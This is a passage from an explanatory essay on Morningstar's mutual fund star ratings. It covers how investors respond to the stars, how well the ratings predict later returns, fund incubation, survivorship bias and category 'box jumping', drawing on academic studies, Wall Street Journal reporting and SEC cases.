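Evans and Sun (2021), in *Models or Stars*, used the same event but compared mutual fund investors with institutions that invested with the same managers in the same strategies. Before the change, flows to mutual funds were closely related to CAPM alphas. Afterward, they became more sensitive to alphas that also remove the effects of company size and value. Institutional flows followed these fuller alphas in both periods and were unrelated to CAPM alphas. Much of the households' apparent adjustment for risk therefore seems to have come from Morningstar's formula.

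The two teams agree about what happened but draw different lessons from it. Ben-David and colleagues say that investors follow the ratings "blindly". Evans and Sun emphasize that a better formula led ordinary investors to adjust for risk in a more sophisticated way, even if those investors didn't know it.

Households also chase returns without relying on star ratings. In the published version of their paper, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) conclude that simple performance-chasing best explains flows for both index and active funds. Yet an index fund's past return is almost no evidence of anyone's ability to pick stocks. Andrea Rossi, a coauthor, says in Eller College of Management's *Why Do Mutual Fund Investors Do What They Do* (2021) that investors fail to distinguish active management from returns that merely reflect the market.

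### Could following the stars be rational?

Morningstar calculates the stars from fund returns, a process that discards much of the information in those returns and adds none. A well-informed investor should therefore have no reason to treat the 90th percentile as special. But Huang and colleagues built a model in which rational investors still sort funds into a few separate grades.

In the model, a fund can pay for research that gives it an advantage, and the advantage wears off at random. Investors can't see whether a fund currently has one, so they estimate the chance from its past results. This estimate is the fund's reputation, and it determines the fund's flows. A fund with better results is more likely to have had the advantage already, but if it has no advantage now, it is less likely to pay for new research. In the simplest version, funds fall into two groups, which the stars label,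 and these two effects cancel exactly within each group, so every fund in a group has the same reputation. A small improvement in results therefore affects a fund's reputation and flows only if it moves the fund into the better group, and then both jump.

The model fits Del Guercio and Tkac's finding that a higher rank without a new star brings no extra money. It fits the events of June 2002 less well. That month, a new formula changed the ratings of more than half of the funds, with no matching change in their research or results. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that each star gained that month went with 4.6% growth in the fund over the next year. If stars only labelled reputations that investors had already worked out, the new ratings should not have moved that money.

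Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest a simpler possibility, that many investors see only the stars and assume each five-star fund is as good as the average one. This shortcut is sensible for people who don't want to study returns, but it leads them to judge a fund that barely earned its fifth star as much better than one that barely missed it. Investors who did study returns could take advantage of this mistake if the extra money made the favored fund harder to manage well. Reuter and Zitzewitz found little sign that it did, so buying the fund just above the cutoff costs an investor almost nothing, and better-informed investors have little reason to bet against it.

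## Do highly rated funds go on to do well?

Most five-star records would fade even if no fund company gamed its rating, because only the part due to skill can be expected to carry over into the next period. In the earlier example of skill and luck, a fund that led its category by five points a year for three years should lead by only about half a point afterwards. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

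Under the same assumptions, two successive three-year records of a fund have only the manager's skill in common, so the correlation between them is 1/(1 + 8.3), or 0.107. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, about 14% of the funds in the top tenth will finish there again, and about 7% will drop to the bottom tenth. With no skill, both figures would be 10%. These differences amount to only a few funds in every hundred, so researchers need large samples to detect them.

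### Tests of the old and new formulas

In *Morningstar Ratings and Mutual Fund Performance*, Blake and Morey (2000) tested the original formula. Morey (2000), in *The Morningstar Mutual Fund Star Ratings*, describes one of their samples, 635 diversified US stock funds that had stars in January 1993 and were open to new investors. When a fund merged or closed, they filled in its remaining months with the average return of similar funds. Dropping it would have caused survivorship bias, the error of judging only from funds that still exist. The monthly Sharpe ratios, after sales charges, were

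| Stars in January 1993 | Funds | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 54 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Four | 203 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Three | 282 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Two | 89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| One | 7 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The differences between three-, four- and five-star funds were not statistically significant, but funds with one or two stars did clearly worse. The sample had only seven one-star funds, though Blake and Morey found much the same pattern from five other starting dates between 1992 and 1997.

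They also ranked the funds by a plain Sharpe ratio and assigned the same number of stars in that order. With three years of returns, this ranking predicted later performance poorly. For the 269 funds with ten-year records, a ten-year Sharpe ratio predicted it as well as Morningstar's stars or slightly better. The length of the record seems to have mattered more than the formula, as one would expect if most of the noise is luck that averages out over time.

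The old formula's broad peer groups also made the ratings worse predictors, because they favored funds in fashionable sectors. *When You Wish Upon a Star* (Zweig, 2007) reports that funds with five stars in 1999 lost 15.7% in 2000, while those with one star gained 6.9%. Morey, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Morningstar's stars shine after overhaul*, called the old stars "terrible predictors of performance".

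Morey and Aron Gottesman then tested the new formula on 1,902 US stock funds that Morningstar had rated on June 30, 2002. In a summary of their paper, LeCompte reports that each additional star was associated with better performance over the next three years. This is a much better result, but the funds all went through the same three years of the market, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,902 unrelated cases would. Morey told Zweig that the winning managers might just have been on a hot streak.

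### The Wall Street Journal and Morningstar

The best-known test is *The Morningstar Mirage* (Grind, McGinty and Krouse, 2017), a Wall Street Journal study of about three million monthly ratings of more than 10,800 funds, going back to 2003. Of the funds with five stars overall, 12% earned five stars for their performance over the following five years and 10% earned one. Half of the funds that gained a fifth star for the first time lost it after three months. Among US stock funds with five stars, 10% earned five stars for the next three years, 7% for the next five and 6% for the next ten. In all three periods, these funds were more likely to earn one star than five.

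Don Phillips replied for Morningstar within days. In *The Wall Street Journal's statistical fog*, Phillips (2017) pointed out that only 10% of funds can have five stars, so a randomly chosen fund has a 10% chance of earning them. By the Journal's count, 14% of five-star funds earned the top grade over the next ten years, which is 40% better than chance. The five groups also finished in the order of their original ratings. Phillips noted that "Five-star funds can't go to six", so a decline from five stars proves little.

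Phillips is right that 10% is the natural benchmark and that some decline was inevitable. But his 14% figure covers all types of funds. For US stock funds, the largest group by assets, the Journal's figures were at or below 10%, so a five-star rating did not improve a buyer's odds of getting five-star performance afterward.

The average ratings look better for Morningstar. Financial Advisor's *Morningstar Responds to Paper's Scathing Criticism of Its Fund Ratings* lists the Journal's results after ten years: 3.0 stars for funds that had started with five, 2.5 for those that had started with three, and 1.9 for those that had started with one. The gap between the top and bottom groups had shrunk from four stars to 1.1. The Journal stressed that five-star funds had become ordinary, but three-star funds had also fallen, so the five-star funds were still half a star ahead of them. Phillips suggests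 that newer funds had taken many of the top ratings.

*Morningstar versus the Wall Street Journal* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017) criticized the Journal for presenting as a discovery what academics had documented since 1999. It also agreed that higher-rated funds had given investors an advantage.

Morningstar's position was less clear than its reply. It told Grind and colleagues that the rating was "not intended to predict future performance", but a month earlier it had published a study saying that the stars pointed to funds "likelier to outperform in the future". Its chief executive, Kunal Kapoor, called the system "a better predictor than it ever has been". These statements don't strictly conflict, because a rating can predict performance without having been designed to, but they make it hard for a buyer to know how much weight to give the stars. Stephen Wendel, Morningstar's head of behavioral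 science, had written in the company's magazine that the industry clearly used the stars to imply that past winners would win again, and that this needed to change.

### How much more do five-star funds earn?

Later star ratings don't measure how much money a buyer stands to gain or lose. In 2016 Morningstar measured returns directly, using funds from around the world between 2003 and 2015, including those that later closed. The sample had up to 44,071 funds in a month.

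One method was to estimate how each fund's return the next month varied with its stars, its fees and its exposure to known risks, and then average the results over all months. Five-star stock funds beat one-star stock funds by 0.09 percentage points a month, or about one point a year. Their lead over three-star stock funds was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. To earn this premium, an investor would have to move into the current five-star funds every month.

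The other method was to buy and hold, which is closer to what people do. Over three years, five-star stock funds returned 27.74% on average and one-star stock funds 25.78%, a difference of about 0.6 points a year. Morningstar concluded that the stars had "moderate" predictive ability. It compared the short-run effect to momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning for a while, and thought that fees probably explained why the gap lasted. Fees in the cutoff study fit this explanation. Five-star funds there charged 0.71 points a year less than one-star funds, enough to account for the whole difference, although that sample was American and mostly from an earlier period.

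Morningstar's most recent detailed test of the stars appears to be Ptak (2022), in *Rating Our Ratings*, which uses returns up to February 2022. Ptak counted a fund as successful if it survived and beat its category average. Higher-rated funds were two to three times as likely to succeed as lower-rated ones. Funds with five stars in February 2012 were almost four times as likely as one-star funds to have four or five stars ten years later. By then, nearly 80% of the one-star funds had closed or had only one or two stars.

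These ratios compare the top of the scale with the bottom, where star ratings have always been most predictive. Someone choosing between a five-star and a three-star fund has less to gain. Ptak also found that even the highest-rated groups trailed their benchmark indexes on average, though an index has no costs. A five-star fund was therefore usually a better choice than a one-star fund, but not than the index.

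### Why good records fade

The Buffalo Emerging Opportunities Fund gained 24% in 2012 and had beaten many similar funds over three years, but few people bought it. It received a fifth star in spring 2013. According to Grind and colleagues, its assets then quadrupled to more than $400 million in five months, and the managers closed it to new investors six months later. In 2014 it lost more than 7% and trailed about 95% of comparable funds, and its rating later fell to two stars. We can't tell from this one fund's history whether the managers had been lucky until 2013, they had changed how they invested, or the fund had become too big for its strategy.

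Luck is the simplest explanation for the fading because it doesn't require anything to change after the rating. The simple model of skill and luck predicted that 14% of top funds would repeat. The Journal's figures for five-star funds were 12% over five years and 14% over ten, so the model accounts for nearly all the fading in funds as a whole. The figures for US stock funds were lower, which may reflect other causes or less skill than the model assumes.

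The best-known evidence that funds change their behavior is Morey's *The Kiss Of Death* (2005), which examined US stock funds after their first five-star rating. The sample was 273 funds from July 1993 to July 2001, according to LeCompte's *The 5-Star Kiss of Death*. Performance fell severely over the three years after the rating. The funds also became riskier and gained less from stocks that had recently been rising, while their fees and trading activity stayed level or declined slightly. Morey concluded that funds change their portfolios somewhat after getting the rating.

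The fall in performance is weak evidence for that conclusion, because any group of funds chosen at its peak will do worse later. The other changes could also be partly regression to the mean. Low volatility helps a fund earn its fifth star, so its risk will tend to look higher afterwards. A fund with excellent returns has usually been holding stocks that were rising. A comparison with funds that narrowly missed the fifth star would be more convincing.

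Successful funds may lose their lead because they grow, even if their managers are skilled and their investors sensible. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed this explanation in 2004, and it would mean that a fading record is not evidence against a manager's skill. Suppose a manager with $100 million can beat similar funds by two points a year after fees, but each further $100 million reduces that lead by half a point, because the manager has to invest in second-best ideas and pushes up prices when trading. Investors notice the skill and add money until the fund reaches $500 million, when the expected lead is zero. The manager is as good as before and now collects fees on five times as much money, but new investors earn nothing extra.

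The theory holds only if size lowers returns, which is hard to test because better managers tend to run bigger funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz got around this by comparing funds on either side of a rating cutoff, where an extra star brings in money for reasons unrelated to skill. In the 2021 version of their study, five-star funds received about 6% more new money over two years than otherwise similar four-star funds, but their returns were not measurably lower. Reuter and Zitzewitz consider their estimates for stock and bond funds precise enough to rule out a size effect that would explain why good performance so rarely lasts.

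That removes most of the support for Berk and Green's explanation of why performance generally fades, and makes luck a more likely one. Reuter and Zitzewitz also point to competition between managers, and Phillips similarly argues that rivals copy good ideas. Reuter and Zitzewitz's result doesn't rule out that growth hurts returns in extreme cases. Growing 6% over two years is very different from quadrupling in five months, especially for a fund that buys shares in small companies.

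### What a first screen can do

Fees are the part of a fund's record that repeats reliably. If 0.7 points of the earlier fund's five-point annual lead came from lower fees, the buyer can expect to keep all of the 0.7 but only about a tenth of the other 4.3, so the expected lead is about 1.2 points instead of half a point. Low-fee funds therefore get more stars. According to Zweig, 69% of five-star US stock funds and 82% of five-star taxable bond funds had below-average expenses at the end of 2006. Zweig thought this was the main reason the stars predicted anything.

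Recent data confirm that low fees help. Morningstar (2026) reports that over the ten years through 2025, 31% of active funds in the cheapest fifth of their categories beat their average passive peer, compared with 17% of the most expensive. But a buyer can look up a fund's expense ratio directly, without the noise that past returns add to star ratings.

Morningstar still presents the stars as a record of the past, and Arnott (2026), in *Ask the Analyst*, calls them "a backward-looking measure". Kapoor, replying for Morningstar in 2017, complained that some advisers rely on the stars alone. One adviser, Donald DeMuth, told Grind and colleagues, "With rare exception, we would want a fund to have five stars." That rule excludes three- and four-star funds that have often done about as well. Advisers would make better use of the rating by excluding one- and two-star funds, since poor records have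 persisted more reliably than good ones.

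## Which track records do fund companies let investors see?

Fund companies use past returns to help decide which new funds to open to the public and which old ones to close or merge. The records investors see are therefore better than the full set that managers produced, even if every published figure is accurate.

### How incubation works

A company that incubates funds starts several small ones with its own or its employees' money. Managers run them for a few months to several years. The company then opens some to the public, advertises their returns and shuts down the rest.

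Outsiders rarely notice the discarded funds. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business explains that incubated funds have no ticker, the short code that investors use to look up a fund. Sponsors often don't report these funds to Morningstar or other data companies until they are ready to open them to the public.

According to *Star Creation* (Palmiter and Taha, 2009), the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from marketing returns that a fund earned before it was registered. But a company can register several funds, keep them out of public view while they build track records, and then advertise the records of the funds it keeps without mentioning the ones it discarded.

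The record may also earn stars. Morningstar requires 36 continuous months of returns, and its stated rule does not ask whether the public could buy the fund in those months. On that wording, a fund that opens after three years of incubation could have a rating almost at once, for returns that no outside investor received. (Morningstar does restrict the use of records from before a model portfolio was listed, and it may suspend the rating of an active fund that held only cash for more than a year after it started.)

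### What the best of ten is worth

Suppose a company starts several funds whose managers have no skill, so that each fund's lead over its category is pure luck and follows a bell curve centered on zero. With two funds, the better record equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is zero in expectation. The gap between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of one draw, and the expected size of such a gap, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So

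expected best of two = ½ × √2 × √(2/π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56 standard deviations

With N funds, the best record falls below some level x only if all N do. If Φ(x) is the chance that one record falls below x, the chance that all do is Φ(x)^N. The expected best record is then

∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. A computer can evaluate this for any N.

Multiplying the answer by the standard deviation of luck, which was five percentage points a year in the earlier examples, converts it into returns. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, used the same figure for simulated funds because it matched the variation in real funds' returns that the market did not explain. Over three years, the standard deviation of average luck is 5/√3, or about 2.9 points a year.

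| Funds started | Best record, in standard deviations | Lead over one year, in points | Lead over three years, in points a year | Chance that at least one ranks in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 65% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 94% |

A company that starts ten funds can therefore expect the best one to beat its category by about 4.4 points a year over three years, and has roughly a two in three chance of having at least one with a five-star record. Richard Evans, a finance professor at Darden, told the school, "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit." The same arithmetic applies to any score that people can try for in private, such as when an AI company tests several models and publishes only the best result.

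A buyer who already discounts for luck does not need to correct further for the hidden funds. Under the earlier assumptions about skill, a three-year lead of 4.4 points implies about half a point of true skill whether the company started one fund or ten, because the other nine records contain no information about this manager. Incubation mainly hurts buyers who take a record at face value, because it shows them more lucky records.

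The discount depends on how much luck there was, though, and the company can increase the luck. If it doubles the yearly noise to ten points, perhaps by holding fewer stocks, the expected lead of the best of ten funds also doubles, to 8.9 points. Only about a quarter of a point of that lead comes from skill. Morningstar's deduction for risk does not remove the incentive to add noise. The deduction is 1.5 times the variance, so the extra noise increases it by about 1.1 points a year, but the best fund gains 4.4. The company bears the losses on the funds it discards, but those losses can be tiny.

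Gibson and Finke (2014), in *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, found that incubated funds drew more money after they opened to the public if their returns were more lottery-like, with an occasional very large gain. They studied 1,698 US stock funds and counted a fund as incubated if it got its ticker at least 12 months after it started, which was true of 23%.

### What happened to incubated funds

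Evans, who also wrote the study with Sun on the 2002 formula change, wanted to measure how incubated funds performed before and after opening, but first he had to identify them. In *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, Evans (2009) describes two signs of an incubated fund. Its early returns were delayed in reaching both Morningstar and the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), which supplies financial data to researchers, and the fund company owned more than 25% of the fund in the meantime.

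The Putnam Research Fund showed both signs. Putnam owned all of it in August 1995. That alone is weak evidence, because companies often provide a new fund's first money. But Putnam was still a principal shareholder until 1998, and the fund's returns were added late to both databases. Evans looked for the discarded funds in SEC filings, which preserve the histories of registered funds that never opened to the public.

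Fund companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds between 1996 and 2005, according to the Darden article. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. The incubated funds attracted more money when they opened, but then their advantage disappeared. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) used later data and put the advantage at up to 3.41% a year. That is close to the table's figure for the best of five funds over three years, although real companies may open several funds at once and incubate them for different periods.

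Fund companies seem to choose which funds to open to the public by the returns that customers look at. In Evans's 2009 paper, the funds that companies opened had beaten the ones they discarded by more than 13 percentage points a year. After adjustment for risk, the difference was not statistically significant. For example, a fund full of technology stocks could have high returns in a technology boom, and its company would open it.

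The same paper suggests that companies understand the difference. Risk-adjusted returns predicted whether they promoted or demoted managers, and total returns did not. Yet companies apparently used total returns to choose which funds to sell.

Evans's two papers are not fully consistent. If companies select on total return, and the funds they opened had no clear lead in alpha over those they discarded, selection may not explain all of the opened funds' 3.5% advantage over other funds. The sample of discarded funds may have been too small to show a difference. Incubated funds may also have had help, or benefited from having no customers whose deposits and withdrawals would force the manager to trade.

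Incubation also biases research. When a fund opens, its company gives databases the fund's earlier returns, but the databases usually never receive the returns of discarded funds. The Darden article reports that this overstated alphas by 0.84% when every fund counted equally. Evans found that excluding small funds does not remove the bias. This is probably because successful incubated funds soon grow large, so a researcher who keeps every fund that reaches a certain size also keeps their flattering early returns.

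Two other filters do remove the returns that the company had already seen when it decided to open the fund to the public. One drops the early part of every fund's record, and the other drops all months before the fund had a ticker. Morningstar's three-year minimum keeps those early returns, because Morningstar waits until a fund has a three-year record and then calculates its first rating from those same three years.

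### Why companies also open weak funds

Shirley and Stark found that 354 of 817 incubated US stock funds, or 43%, had trailed the average for their investment objective before they opened. If companies used incubation only to pick winners, they would almost never open a fund with a bad record. The better of two unskilled funds trails the average a quarter of the time, and the best of five only about 3% of the time.

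These weaker funds tended to have objectives that were attracting a lot of money. When customers want small-company funds, for example, a fund company that lacks one can earn fees by opening even a mediocre one. The weaker funds also stayed in incubation longer, which suggests that companies waited for a good record and eventually opened some funds without one. Companies opened funds sooner when results were better, which left less time for lucky returns to average out.

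*Essays on Delegated Asset Management* (Garavito, 2010) makes the best case for incubation. A manager whose customers can withdraw money at any time has to avoid investments that may look bad for a year before they pay off. During incubation, the manager can try such investments and learn about unfamiliar companies. After opening, incubated funds held more concentrated portfolios and more stocks that are hard to trade than other new funds. The stocks they bought also did better, by 0.31% a month.

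Garavito still found signs of opportunism, as companies tended to open funds when their returns over the previous 12 months were above the industry median, and those returns fell back after about 15 months. But incubated funds received a smaller share of the money going to new funds in their first year, by about 2.5 percentage points, after allowing for performance since opening and other factors. Evans found higher flows, but the two studies measured flows differently. It remains uncertain how much money a good incubation record attracts by itself, though it seems clearer that companies try to use one.

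### Help that only a small fund can use

A fund company can also deliberately improve an incubated record, for example by giving the fund shares in initial public offerings (IPOs), the first sales of companies' shares to the public. Shares in a "hot" offering jump in price as soon as trading begins, so anyone who can buy at the offering price makes a quick profit. If a fund makes $10 a share on 200 shares, the $2,000 profit adds 0.7 percentage points to the return of a $300,000 fund but only 0.002 percentage points to that of a $110 million fund.

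The SEC described such a case in *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* (1999). For most of 1996, the Van Kampen Growth Fund held between $200,000 and $380,000, all from the company and people connected with it. It bought 100 to 400 shares in each of 31 hot offerings and returned 61.99% for the year, 20 percentage points more than the next fund in its category. More than half of that return came from the offerings.

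Van Kampen opened the fund on February 3, 1997, and advertised the return and the first-place ranking. In less than six weeks, the fund grew from 14 shareholders to 14,883 and sold about $109 million of shares. Sachtleben, the chief investment officer for stocks, had ordered a study of how much the offerings had contributed to the return, but did not tell the fund's trustees about it. The company paid a $100,000 penalty and Sachtleben paid $25,000, without admitting or denying most of the findings. A 1% annual fee on a $110 million fund brings in $1.1 million a year.

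Helping a small fund can come at the expense of investors in the company's other funds, as in the related case of *The Dreyfus Corporation and Michael L. Schonberg* (2000). The fund in that case was open to the public from the start, so Dreyfus had not incubated it, but it began with only $2 million. Schonberg managed it alongside three much larger funds. In its first fiscal year, it received shares in 97 of the 109 offerings that the funds took part in. First-day gains on those shares accounted for 70 percentage points of its 82% return, and investors in the larger funds missed out on those gains.

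The fund grew to $154 million in eight months. It then lost 17% in three months, yet Dreyfus kept advertising its return since inception. Dreyfus paid $950,000 and Schonberg paid $50,000 to settle the case, again without admitting or denying the main findings.

In both cases the SEC objected to what the companies had concealed about the source of the returns. It did not punish Van Kampen for incubating a fund, and under either order a company could still start ten funds and advertise the luckiest. Palmiter and Taha want the SEC to require more disclosure or ban incubation. Evans told Darden that teaching investors to use better measures would work better than regulation. Disclosure seems a modest step that could help with both aims, because an advertisement that gave the average return of all ten funds would teach its readers a good deal.

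### How poor records disappear

A fund company can remove a poor record from view by liquidating the fund (selling its holdings and returning the money to investors) or by merging it into another fund. In a merger, investors receive shares of the surviving fund, so the company continues to manage their money and collect fees.

Carhart assembled a history of 2,071 diversified US stock funds from 1962 to 1995, including 725 that had disappeared by the end of that period. About 3.6% of funds disappeared in an average year, most of them through mergers. The funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about four percentage points a year. Liquidated funds were only 5% the size of the average fund, probably too small for their future fees to justify the cost of a merger.

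A single bad year rarely ended a fund. Of the funds that disappeared, 62% had performed below the median over their last 12 months, but almost 80% had done so over their last five years.

Evans found in a 2009 paper that total returns also predicted closures, while alphas did not. A fund whose total return was one standard deviation above average was about three quarters as likely as usual to close. Closures were most common when funds were three to five years old, which is when they receive their first stars. Evans did not include ratings in the calculation, so the timing only suggests a link between ratings and closures.

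More recent data show the same pattern. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of US stock funds in the bottom quarter for performance merged or liquidated within the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara (2026), in *US Active/Passive Barometer*, followed active funds that hold both value and growth stocks of large American companies. By the end of 2025, only 62.4% of the funds that existed ten years earlier had survived, and 36.5% of those that existed twenty years earlier. The ten-year figure implies that about 4.6% of the remaining funds disappeared each year.

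### How much survivorship bias adds

Averaging the records of today's funds leaves out most of the worst records. Carhart measured this survivorship bias by comparing the average return of surviving funds with that of all funds, over every period the data allowed. The bias was 0.17% a year in one-year samples, 0.43% in five-year samples and about 1% in samples longer than fifteen years. Earlier researchers, using other data and methods, had found a bias of zero to 2%.

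A bias of 1% a year can make funds as a group appear to beat the market when they actually trail it. Over the 34 years Carhart studied, the surviving funds beat the stock market index by 0.5% a year, but all funds together trailed it by 0.6%.

The bias grows with time because companies close funds after several bad years. If they closed every fund that had one year below some threshold, each year's average would omit the same share of bad results, and a longer sample would be no more biased than a short one. It is different if a fund has to fail over a longer period. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and a company closes a fund after two bad years in a row. Three years can go in eight ways, and a fund survives five of them:

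good, good, good
good, good, bad
good, bad, good
bad, good, good
bad, good, bad

Four of the five survivors had a good middle year, while three had a good first year and three had a good last year. The middle year is part of two overlapping tests, so a fund with a bad middle year survives only if the years before and after it are good. Longer samples have more of these middle years. In very long samples, about 72% of the survivors' years are good, compared with a true rate of 50%.

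The bias also makes a buyer's chance of success look higher than it is. Armour and colleagues found that 8.1% of the active funds described above both survived for ten years and beat the average of comparable index funds. Among the survivors alone, the share was 13%, so someone who studied only today's list would overestimate the odds of picking a winner by more than half.

Fund closures can also make ratings look less informative. Carhart found that omitting closed funds weakens the evidence that performance persists, because the funds that repeatedly did badly are missing. The Wall Street Journal's ten-year averages probably have this problem, since a closed fund has no later rating to average. The 1.9-star average for funds that began with one star likely reflects the better funds in that group.

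### Do closed funds count in the stars?

Morningstar's formula excludes funds that have shut down. It requires 36 months of returns ending with the month of the rating, and a fund that has shut down has no return for that month. Morningstar therefore ranks a fund's ten-year record only against funds that also lasted ten years.

Closures raise the average return of the funds that remain but, as an earlier example showed, can cost them stars. Suppose the 30 funds with the worst records in a category of 100 close. The others keep their places, but Morningstar now applies its cutoffs to 70 funds:

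| Stars | Places among 100 funds | Places among 70 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 1–10 | 1–7 |
| Four | 11–32 | 8–22 |
| Three | 33–67 | 23–47 |
| Two | 68–90 | 48–63 |
| One | 91–100 | 64–70 |

The fund in tenth place drops from five stars to four. In all, 36 of the 70 survivors lose at least one star, and those in places 64 to 67 lose two.

New funds replace closed funds in the three-year ranking, but they cannot enter the ten-year ranking until they are ten years old. If 62.4% of a group survives for ten years and all the closed funds would have ranked below the survivors, the middle survivor ranks about 31% of the way down the original group. Morningstar gives it three stars for the ten years, but it would get four if it were ranked against all the funds that an investor could have bought at the start.

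A fund company still gains by closing its weak funds, because one closure hardly moves the cutoffs in a large category. A company with 40 funds across many categories might have ratings that match Morningstar's curve, with four funds at five stars, nine at four, 14 at three, nine at two and four at one. It can advertise that 13 of its 40 funds, or about a third, have four or five stars. If it merges away the 13 funds with one or two stars, it can say the same of 13 of its 27 remaining funds, or nearly half. If every company did this, Morningstar would still have to give one or two stars to about a third of the remaining funds, and the advantage would disappear.

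## Can a fund raise its rating by changing whom it is compared with?

A fund can gain a star without a better record if Morningstar moves it to a weaker category. For example, a fund earns three stars if its three-year MRAR ranks 60% of the way down among large-company growth funds. If Morningstar then moves it to a category where the same MRAR ranks 30% of the way down, it gets four stars. Its five- and ten-year ratings may also change, because Morningstar ranks the whole record in the current category.

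Under the earlier assumptions about skill and luck, the three-year records of similar funds have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points a year. On a bell curve, a fund 60% of the way down the ranking is 0.25 standard deviations below average, and a fund 30% of the way down is 0.52 above. To move a fund from the first position to the second, the new category's average has to be lower by 0.77 × 3.1, or about 2.4 points a year. Over ten years, a gap of roughly one and a half points is enough because luck averages out more. A fund that has just missed a cutoff can move up a rating with hardly any gap between the category averages.

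Morningstar decides which category a fund belongs in. The fund company can appeal, but Morningstar's *A Better Way to Look at Allocation Funds* says the firm generally rejects appeals based only on a different view of how the category should be defined. The company does control what the fund buys, though, and the holdings largely determine the category. Morningstar sorts stock portfolios into nine style boxes by company size (large, medium or small) and by style (value, growth or a blend of the two). Most US stock fund categories have the same names as the boxes, but the box describes only the latest portfolio, while the category reflects three years of portfolios (Morningstar 2009). Analysts also review a fund's returns and stated strategy before assigning the category.

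### The adjustment for category changes

From June 2002 until late 2016, Morningstar adjusted the overall rating of any fund that had changed category. For each past month, it looked up how similar the fund's category at the time was to its current one. The similarity was 1 for the same category, generally 0.5 for neighbors on the grid, such as large blend and large value, and 0.25 for diagonal neighbors. For many other pairs it was zero. Morningstar averaged these numbers over three, five and ten years to get D3, D5 and D10, and used them to change the weights of the three ratings:

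weight of the ten-year stars = 0.5 × D10 / (0.2 × D3 + 0.3 × D5 + 0.5 × D10)

The other two weights had the same denominator, with 0.2 × D3 or 0.3 × D5 on top. For a fund with a ten-year record that moves once, to a neighboring category, the formula gives

| | 3-year stars | 5-year stars | 10-year stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moved | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Moved this month | 20.3% | 30.1% | 49.7% |
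| Moved three years ago | 26.1% | 31.4% | 42.5% |

Right after a move, almost every month in all three periods had a similarity of 0.5, so the adjustment nearly cancelled out. It also didn't change the ranks, which give the fund its extra star. A fund that moved to a weaker category in 2010 could therefore benefit almost as much as one that moved in 2020. When Morningstar (2016) announced the end of the adjustment, it listed the table of similarities among "minor features", which is consistent with the adjustment's small effect.

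Morningstar does not use its stronger remedy, a three-year suspension of the fund's rating, for moves of this kind. It reserves suspension for major changes of strategy, after which comparing the old record with the new category would be misleading. A fund is eligible for suspension only if it has switched between broad asset classes, such as from international stocks to taxable bonds, or has held cash for an exceptionally long time. Morningstar reasons that most category changes do not alter a fund's character.

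### Box jumping

In *Box Jumping*, Cohen, Kim and So argue that managers deliberately change their holdings to move into weaker categories, which they call "box jumping". Their main sample, according to LeCompte's *Style Jumping to Boost Morningstar Fund Ratings*, was active US and global stock funds from 1997 to 2007, including funds that later closed. The trade publication Investment Officer reports that it contained 2,300 funds, about 9% of which jumped each year. Over the whole period, 24% of funds and 37% of managers jumped at least once.

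From 2003 to 2022, about 35% of funds that switched comparison groups gained stars in the month they switched, and about 15% lost stars. The average change in rating was close to zero in the five years before June 2002 and a gain of about a third of a star in the five years after.

This contrast is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Until June 2002 Morningstar ranked all US stock funds together, so changing boxes could have little effect on a fund's rating, whatever its manager intended. The managers' trades are stronger evidence. Cohen and colleagues found that funds near the border of a weaker box were more likely to buy stocks that would move them across it. If crossing a border would have lowered the fund's rating, managers tended to trade away from it.

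Jumps were more common among experienced managers, managers who had gained stars from an earlier jump, and funds that trailed their peers. They were less common among funds with a style in their name, such as "small cap growth", and funds whose company already had another fund in the neighboring box. These patterns fit a deliberate strategy, though a style name or a sister fund would also discourage drift that had nothing to do with ratings.

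Investors don't seem to notice how a fund gained its star. The amount of money that upgrades from box jumping brought in was not statistically different from the amount that other upgrades did. An experiment in *Ratings and Asset Allocation* (McDonald and Rietz, 2018) suggests that better-informed investors would not do much better, because knowledge and experience did not reduce the harm from within-category ratings.

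Fund companies earn more when a new comparison group raises a fund's rating. IFA's *Beware Fund Companies Gaming Ratings System*, written for a firm that sells index-fund portfolios, quotes the full paper's estimate that each upgrade brought in an extra $1.05 million in fees a year, an increase of about 12%. Assets grew by 6.7% over the next 12 months, and Investment Officer reports that management fees rose by 5%. Together, these two increases are consistent with the 12% rise in fee income (1.067 × 1.05 ≈ 1.12).

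Returns to the funds' investors, adjusted for market risk, fell by 0.21 percentage points a quarter, or 0.84 points a year. If a fund charges 1% a year and an extra $1.05 million is 12% of its fees, it has about $875 million in assets. Its investors would then lose about $7.4 million a year, seven times what the company gained.

Cohen and colleagues think that returns fall because managers leave their areas of expertise. Part of the fall may instead come from the adjustment, which is based on CAPM and does not allow for company size or value. If a fund moves into a style that has been doing badly and continues to do badly, the fund's CAPM alpha will be low even if the manager picks stocks as well as before.

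Funds that reached five stars by switching comparison groups trailed other newly upgraded five-star funds by about eight percentage points over the next five years, or about 1.6 points a year. Their weaker earlier records would explain some of that gap but probably not all of it, because in the earlier model only about a tenth of a three-year lead comes from skill.

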